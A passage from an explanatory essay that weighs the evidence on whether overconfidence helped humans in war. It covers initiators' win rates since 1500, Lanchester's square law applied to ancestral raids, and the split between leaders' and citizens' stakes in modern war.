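The problem with overconfident explorers also arises in war. A bold man's neighbours share the victory without taking his risk of death, which makes it harder for genes for boldness to spread. Johnson and colleagues cite models in which a willingness to risk death in war spreads through competition between groups, but only when that competition is strong.

### How often do states win the wars they start?

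Johnson and colleagues report that states lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started after 1500, and most of those they started after 1945. The first range comes from Wang and Ray, who studied wars involving great powers and found that the initiators won 56%, 52%, 53%, 74% and 67% of their wars in five successive centuries from 1495.

The claim about the period since 1945 comes from Lindley and Schildkraut's *Is War Rational?*, a study of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991. The next table averages the results from the two databases they used. The last row covers part of the period in the row above.

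| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

After 1945, initiators therefore neither won nor lost most of their wars. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the databases disagree about who started 22 of the 79 wars. One lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because it defines the initiator as the side that took the first military action of any kind. The data include only 23 wars since 1945, so judging two of them differently would change the success rate by about 9 percentage points. But the success rate has fallen since the nineteenth century under every coding method that Lindley and Schildkraut tried.

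Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, examines 88 uses of force between states since 1945, including military interventions as well as wars. He finds low rates of military and political success for initiators, and miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the cases. In his earlier study of wars since 1648, initiators won about half of their wars but achieved their political goals in only about a quarter.

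Lindley and Schildkraut treat defeat as a sign of miscalculation, but a state can judge the odds correctly and still start a war it will probably lose, as in Johnson's example of the oil-rich island. They themselves mention the argument that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt knew he could not win militarily when he attacked Israel in 1973, but hoped the war would lead to a favourable settlement.

Lebow's evidence about how leaders decide is more direct. He finds that leaders often ignored information they could have used, made no serious estimate of costs and benefits, and believed in success because they needed to. This fits poorly with the contest model, where overconfidence makes up for information that nobody can get. Still, war involves real uncertainty. In Lindley and Schildkraut's data, even initiators with at least three times their opponents' strength won only 62% of the time.

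None of these counts compares overconfident leaders with accurate ones in similar situations, which is what an evolutionary argument needs. Single cases are even weaker evidence. Ethical Systems' *Can Geopolitical Decision-Making Benefit from a Little Bias?* reviews a 2020 book in which Johnson argues that great confidence, arguably overconfidence, helped George Washington keep fighting the British after losing most of his battles. But George Custer was also confident at the Little Bighorn, where Johnson and MacKay quote him as saying "We've got them!" shortly before he died.

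### Small raids and modern armies

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman suggest that overconfidence may have benefited states in the past, before conquest became so expensive, but they do not claim that it still does. Johnson's comparison with the taste for high-calorie food relies on the same *mismatch* argument, which works only if the bias was useful in ancestral conflicts.

Johnson and MacKay try to reconstruct those conflicts with equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. If fighters can only duel one-to-one, a group's strength is proportional to its numbers. If everyone can attack at once, its strength is proportional to the square of its numbers, because the larger side can gang up on its opponents. Suppose one side outnumbers an equally skilled and armed enemy by three to one and fights until the enemy is wiped out. Each member of the larger side has a one in three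 chance of dying in a series of duels, but only about a one in 18 chance if everyone can attack at once.

Johnson and MacKay think that deadly ancestral fights were mostly raids in which the larger side could gang up on the smaller, so selection led people to feel much stronger in a group. Three men facing one would feel nine times as strong as their opponent. In a modern war, where weapons and terrain often prevent ganging up, the same feeling would make them overconfident.

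This could explain overconfidence today, but it does not show that selection ever favoured a false belief. Under the square law, three men really are nine times as strong as one, so our ancestors would have been right to feel that powerful when they outnumbered an enemy.

Raiders also seem to judge their chances well. In 1771 the explorer Samuel Hearne travelled with a group of Dene who attacked an Inuit camp in the Arctic. The Dene scouted the camp, worked out from its five tents that they outnumbered the occupants, waited until the Inuit were asleep and killed them all without losing anyone. Chimpanzees also seem to weigh numbers carefully. When researchers played them the calls of unseen strangers, their willingness to approach roughly followed the square law. If raids caused most of the deaths, selection for accurate judgement should have been strong.

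Battles may offer better support for the mismatch argument. In the small-scale societies that Johnson and MacKay describe, battles tend to be ritualised, involve roughly equal numbers and kill few people. A failed bluff would do little harm, while a successful one might win territory or respect. These conditions could favour overconfidence in the way the contest model predicts. Modern weapons would later have made the same bluff far more dangerous. This version of the argument lacks evidence that people gained enough territory or respect from these displays to affect how many children they raised.

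Researchers also disagree about how much war shaped human evolution. Johnson and MacKay cite estimates that war caused about 15% of male deaths in archaeological and ethnographic samples. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson, in *Born to Live*, accepts that chimpanzees have sometimes made war, but questions whether evolution gave them or humans a tendency to do so. Even a high death rate would show only that selection could have acted on how people fight, not whether the men who died had been too confident or too timid.

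The most useful evidence would come from small-scale conflicts in which researchers knew what the fighters expected, how many were hurt and what the winners gained. They could then compare how many surviving children more and less confident men of equal ability had. They would have to count the men who died young, because a study of living warriors would include only the bold men who were lucky.

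Modern war also separates the people who decide from the people who fight, whereas a man who leads a small raid can die through his own misjudgement. Suppose a war has a 40% chance of success. The leader gains 10 from victory and loses 2 from defeat, while an ordinary citizen gains 1 or loses 3. On average, the war is worth 2.8 to the leader and −1.4 to the citizen, so a leader who judges the odds perfectly will still start it. A disastrous war is therefore not always a sign of overconfidence.
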